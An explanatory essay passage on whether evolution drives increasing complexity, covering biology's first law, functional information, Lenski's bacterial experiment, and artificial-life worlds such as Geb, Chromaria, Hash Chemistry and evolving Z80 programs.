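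Suppose two legs differ in length by 10 units, and the next mutation makes the difference 9 or 11 with equal probability. The expected difference is still 10, as in a random walk far from any boundary. But the square of the difference rises from 100 to an average of 101, and it would rise by 1 on average from any other starting point. Whether biology's first law predicts a passive trend or a driven one therefore depends partly on how we measure difference. In *A Quantitative Formulation Of Biology's First Law*, McShea, Wang and Brandon (2019) worked out how large an increase to expect, so that researchers can separate it from the effects of selection and constraint.

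*Preposterous Universe's Origins of Biological Complexity* discusses some evidence from fruit flies. Leonore Fleming and McShea compared laboratory mutants, which face little selection, with normal flies and found that the mutants had more varied parts. But researchers may notice and keep mutants because they look odd, which would exaggerate the effect.

Barrett, Clatterbuck and colleagues (2012), in *Puzzles for ZFEL, McShea and Brandon's zero force evolutionary law*, object to the law itself. If a population has two equally common versions of a gene, and there is no mutation or selection, chance will eventually eliminate one version, so variation falls. McShea and Brandon reply that a lack of mutation is a constraint, so the law doesn't apply. But they also count mutation as a force. The law's special form assumes no constraints or forces, so it would require mutation to be both present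 and absent. If we stop counting mutation as a force, the law is false, because chance can still reduce variation when mutations are rare.

This is a good objection to a law meant to hold for genes, organisms and populations. It is weaker against the claim about parts, because an animal's left leg cannot replace its right leg through drift. Barrett and colleagues also point out that the special form excludes populations that exert selection on each other, as predators and prey do in an arms race, so if complexity rises in the way the law describes, conflict is not the reason.

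Accidents can also make parts depend on each other. Suppose one protein happens to stick to another, with no benefit to the cell. The second protein can then acquire a mutation that would have ruined it without the first. The cell now needs both proteins, although the pair works no better than the single protein did before. Biologists call this constructive neutral evolution. *Constructive Neutral Evolution 20 Years Later* (Muñoz-Gómez, Bilolikar and colleagues, 2021) lists many features of cells that may have become more complex this way.

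### A law of increasing function?

Wong, Cleland and colleagues (2023), in *On the roles of function and selection in evolving systems*, proposed a law that covers stars and minerals as well as life. It concerns functional information,

I = −log₂ F,

where F is the fraction of all possible arrangements that perform a given function at least as well as the one in question. For example, there are 4¹⁰, or about a million, possible RNA molecules with ten units. If 1,024 of them can speed up a reaction by a certain amount, that ability has 10 bits of functional information. If only one can, it has 20 bits.

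According to the proposed law, functional information increases when many different arrangements undergo selection for a function. Wong and colleagues name arms races as one cause of this increase, and suggest that competitors that process information can drive each other to become ever more sophisticated. They cite the long conflict between cells and viruses. Quanta Magazine (2025) describes a 2007 simulation in which Robert Hazen and Jack Szostak found that functional information increased as algorithms evolved to carry out computations.

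Selection for a function is almost guaranteed to increase functional information, because it favours arrangements that perform the function better. These are usually rarer, and functional information measures how rare they are. It differs from complexity measured as a count of parts or decisions. If few possible sodium channels resist newt toxin as well as the best ones in garter snakes, the snakes' functional information rose during their arms race with newts, even though they gained no new part.

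Wong and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can calculate functional information for most systems of interest, because this requires knowing how well every possible arrangement would work. They also accept that evolution can slow in an unchanging environment and that functions can decline when selection no longer maintains them, which makes the law more realistic but harder to test.

The evolutionary geneticist Michael Lynch (2025) rejects the proposal in *Complexity myths and the misappropriation of evolutionary theory*, arguing that there is no evidence that natural selection persistently favors complexity, and plenty against it. For example, ribosomes, the structures that build proteins, are more complex in plants, animals and fungi than in bacteria, but do not work faster or more accurately. Lynch thinks such additions accumulate in small populations because selection there is too weak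 to remove them. Large animals might therefore have complex cells for reasons unrelated to hunting or escaping.

Lynch also holds that complexity has grown in only a small number of lineages. The blog post *Michael Lynch takes apart two attempts to forge new evolutionary "laws"* (Why Evolution Is True, 2025) agrees with most of his critique but disputes this point, arguing that most multicellular lineages have become more complex than their distant ancestors.

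Another critic, Root-Bernstein, objected that the law ignores how common simple organisms are. Wong, Bartlett and colleagues (2024), in *Reply to Root-Bernstein*, answered that the law allows simple things to persist, and that complexity may level off in bounded systems, such as minerals. They added that bacteria look simple only in isolation, because most live in communities that share nutrients and divide up tasks. But a community can gain complexity while its members lose it, so this doesn't show that bacterial cells have become more complex.

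### Conflict and complexity come apart

Parasites are in lasting conflict with their hosts, yet they often lose parts. *Why Evolution Is True* notes that tapeworms have lost their digestive system and many of their senses. *The evolution of universal adaptations of life is driven by universal properties* mentions a more extreme case, a salmon parasite that has lost the entire genome of its mitochondria, the structures that normally help cells use oxygen. Conflict did not prevent these losses, but it need not have caused them either. A tapeworm lives in food that its host has already digested, so a gut of its own would bring little benefit.

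Conversely, bacteria in one experiment improved for decades without predators. In 1988 Richard Lenski started 12 populations of *E. coli* from a single strain. Almost every day since, researchers have moved 1 per cent of each population to fresh medium with a little glucose. They can make the bacteria compete against ancestors revived from frozen samples.

After 50,000 generations, the bacteria grew about 70 per cent faster than their ancestors in these contests. Roughly two-thirds of the gain came in the first 10,000 generations, but fitness had not stopped rising. In 2013 Michael Wiser, Noah Ribeck and Lenski found that a curve of the form

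fitness = (bt + 1)^a,

where t is the number of generations and a and b are positive constants, fitted better than a curve with a ceiling. The gains on this curve get ever smaller but never end. Lasting improvement therefore does not require an enemy that keeps improving.

Improvement did not bring much complexity either. All 12 populations lost the ability to feed on the sugar ribose, and their genomes became slightly shorter on average. The exception was one population that evolved the ability to feed on citrate in the presence of oxygen after about 31,000 generations. A duplicated stretch of DNA had put an existing gene under new control.

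Lenski's experiment excludes predators and phages, but the bacteria still compete and can coevolve with each other. In several flasks, different types have coexisted for thousands of generations, partly because each changes the conditions for the other.

A difficult landscape can also favour complexity. *Environmental Influence on the Evolution of Morphological Complexity in Machines* reports simulations that selected virtual machines only for how far they travelled. In several icy environments, their body shapes became more complex as they got better at moving, even though they had no opponents. In Avida, by contrast, predators affected how much prey used their senses, but walls had no detectable effect. Conflict is thus one of several possible sources of complexity, and its importance depends on what else the organisms need to do.

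### Measuring whether evolution keeps going

If life is open-ended, an artificial world might be too, and researchers could then change its rules to find out why. First they need a way to recognise open-endedness. In the 1990s Mark Bedau, Norman Packard and colleagues developed activity statistics, which track how long the components of an evolving system persist. A component can be a gene, a program or a family of species. Its activity rises by one for every time step in which it exists. If D components are present and component i has activity aᵢ, the mean activity is

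(a₁ + a₂ + … + a_D)/D.

Suppose three families have existed for 10, 40 and 70 million years. If each family gains one unit of activity per million years, their mean activity is 40. If all three survive another 10 million years, the mean rises to 50, although nothing new has evolved. Bedau and colleagues therefore also count new activity, which comes from components that have only just lasted long enough to suggest they are useful.

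To find out how long a gene must last before its persistence suggests it is useful, researchers run a "neutral shadow" of the system, with the same number of births and deaths but with the individuals that reproduce and die chosen at random. If no gene in the shadow lasts more than 50 generations, a gene that lasts 500 in the real system probably does something useful.

In 1998 Bedau, Emile Snyder and Packard used these statistics to sort evolving systems into three classes: no adaptive activity, bounded activity and unbounded activity. In their tests, runs of Echo, John Holland's artificial world in which agents fight, trade and mate, had bounded activity at best. Only the fossil record was in the unbounded class, because new families kept appearing and lasting while the total number of families grew.

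The comparison is not quite even, because the fossil record has no neutral shadow. Bedau and colleagues instead had to assume that families that left fossils had persisted because they were well adapted. Younger rocks also tend to preserve more species, which can exaggerate growth in diversity. Finally, the statistics measure persistence rather than complexity, so a world that kept producing new and successful kinds of beetle, none more complex than the last, could still be in the unbounded class.

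Alastair Channon's Geb, an artificial world in which organisms with evolving neural networks move around, reproduce and kill one another, later reached that class. In 2019 Channon tested whether the most complex organisms in Geb could keep getting more complex. Their complexity levelled off if either the size of the world or the maximum size of a neural network stayed fixed. When Channon increased both together, conflict could sustain growth in complexity, but the growth was only logarithmic, so each doubling of the limits added about the same amount.

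### What an open-ended world might need

In 2014 Lisa Soros and Kenneth Stanley proposed four conditions that they thought every open-ended system must meet:

1. Individuals must do something non-trivial before they can reproduce.
2. New individuals must create new ways to meet this requirement.
3. Individuals must decide for themselves how and where they interact with the world.
4. There must be no limit in principle on how large and complex individuals can become.

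Soros and Stanley built a world called Chromaria to test their proposed conditions for open-ended evolution. Its coloured creatures can reproduce only if they find a place that matches their own colours well enough. They then become part of the landscape and provide new places for others. When Soros and Stanley broke some of the conditions, evolution became less productive. This supports the conditions, but one world cannot show that every open-ended system needs them.

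Predators and prey can meet the second condition, since a new prey species is a new source of food. A tree that provides a home for orchids can also meet it, without any arms race. Evolved robots with fixed bodies and Core War programs limited to 100 instructions fail the fourth condition.

Tim Taylor proposed a partly different list in 2015. It includes reliable reproduction, room for an almost unlimited variety of individuals and interactions, and parents that can have offspring more complex than themselves. Small mutations must also lead from one workable organism to another, and something must keep evolution going. Coevolution could keep it going, but not if no small mutation led to a workable new form, as in the early experiments where phages could not overcome bacterial resistance.

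In 2016 Taylor and colleagues recommended distinguishing the signs of open-endedness, such as continual novelty or growing complexity, from the mechanisms that might cause them. Otherwise, researchers could call a system open-ended merely because it had the mechanisms they expected to produce open-endedness.

### Artificial worlds in 2025 and 2026

*Characterizing Open-Ended Evolution Through Undecidability Mechanisms in Random Boolean Networks (2025)* notes that there is no full consensus on a definition of open-ended evolution, and that some proposed measures make sense only in Avida. *TerraLingua (2026)*, which studies a world of language-model agents with no set goals, points out that most definitions require researchers to decide in advance what to count, but an open-ended system may produce kinds of novelty that nobody anticipated.

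*An Information-Theoretic Definition for Open-Ended Learning (2026)* shows that neither unbounded rewards nor an infinite set of possible actions guarantees open-endedness. For example, an agent that earned one more point every time it pressed the same button could increase its score forever without learning anything new.

In Hiroki Sayama's minimal model, Hash Chemistry, simple units can form groups of any size, so the number of possible groups is unlimited. A mathematical function gives each possible group a fitness value. In the original simulations, new kinds of group kept appearing at a nearly constant rate, and the groups that reproduced gradually became larger. Neither happened when Sayama replaced the fitness function with random numbers. *Hash Chemistry (2026)* develops the idea into a family of minimal models for the growth of complexity. But the fitness values are arbitrary, so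 a larger group need not be able to do anything a smaller one cannot.

Jha, Cicala and colleagues (2026), in *Tapes Together Strong*, studied conflict more directly. They started with 16,384 programs, each with 32 random bytes of code for the Z80, a 1970s processor. In each round, the computer gives every program 24 units of energy and joins the programs in pairs. Each instruction uses one unit, and a program with more energy than its partner runs faster. There is no command for reproduction, so a program has to evolve code that copies itself over its partner.

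Programs can also steal energy from each other, but the thief receives only 80 per cent of what the victim loses, and the rest disappears. Stealing benefits a program in a single encounter, but if both programs steal, they may run too slowly to copy themselves. Self-copying programs evolved from the random code, and stealing remained rare even when the computer paired programs at random.

Waste alone does not explain this. When Jha and colleagues varied the share of stolen energy that reached the thief from 25 to 95 per cent, the average proportion of thieves stayed between 17 and 21 per cent. In a simpler model, the researchers changed only the order of events. Thieves took over if the energy they had just stolen helped determine who reproduced, but cooperators took over if this was determined before the theft. The outcome of a conflict can therefore depend on how reproduction works, which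 can itself evolve in the main experiment.

Complexity was higher when programs interacted only with their neighbours on a grid than when they met at random. The difference mattered most when some places received more energy than others. In that case, programs that met at random stayed simple and poor in energy, while those on the grid evolved more complex code, first in the rich areas and later in the poorer ones. Jha and colleagues suggest that local encounters help because programs that don't steal end up next to their relatives.

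They measured complexity as the variety of bytes in the whole population minus the size of the population after compression. Random bytes score close to zero because they don't compress, and so does a single repeated byte, because it has no variety. Structured code should score higher than both. But a population of identical copies of one program with 32 different bytes would also score highly, close to 5 bits per byte, however simple the program was. Programs on the grid were much more alike than those that met at random, so part of their higher score may reflect better copying rather than more complex programs.

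Programs also evolved the ability to solve simple addition problems more often when free energy was scarce than when it was plentiful. When they could earn energy either alone or through a task that rewarded both partners, they evolved to favour the shared task. However, even a program that never steals reproduces by overwriting another. The experiment therefore shows that complex code can evolve while one kind of conflict is rare, but not that it can evolve without conflict. Because no program can exceed 32 bytes, the world also fails Soros and Stanley's fourth condition.
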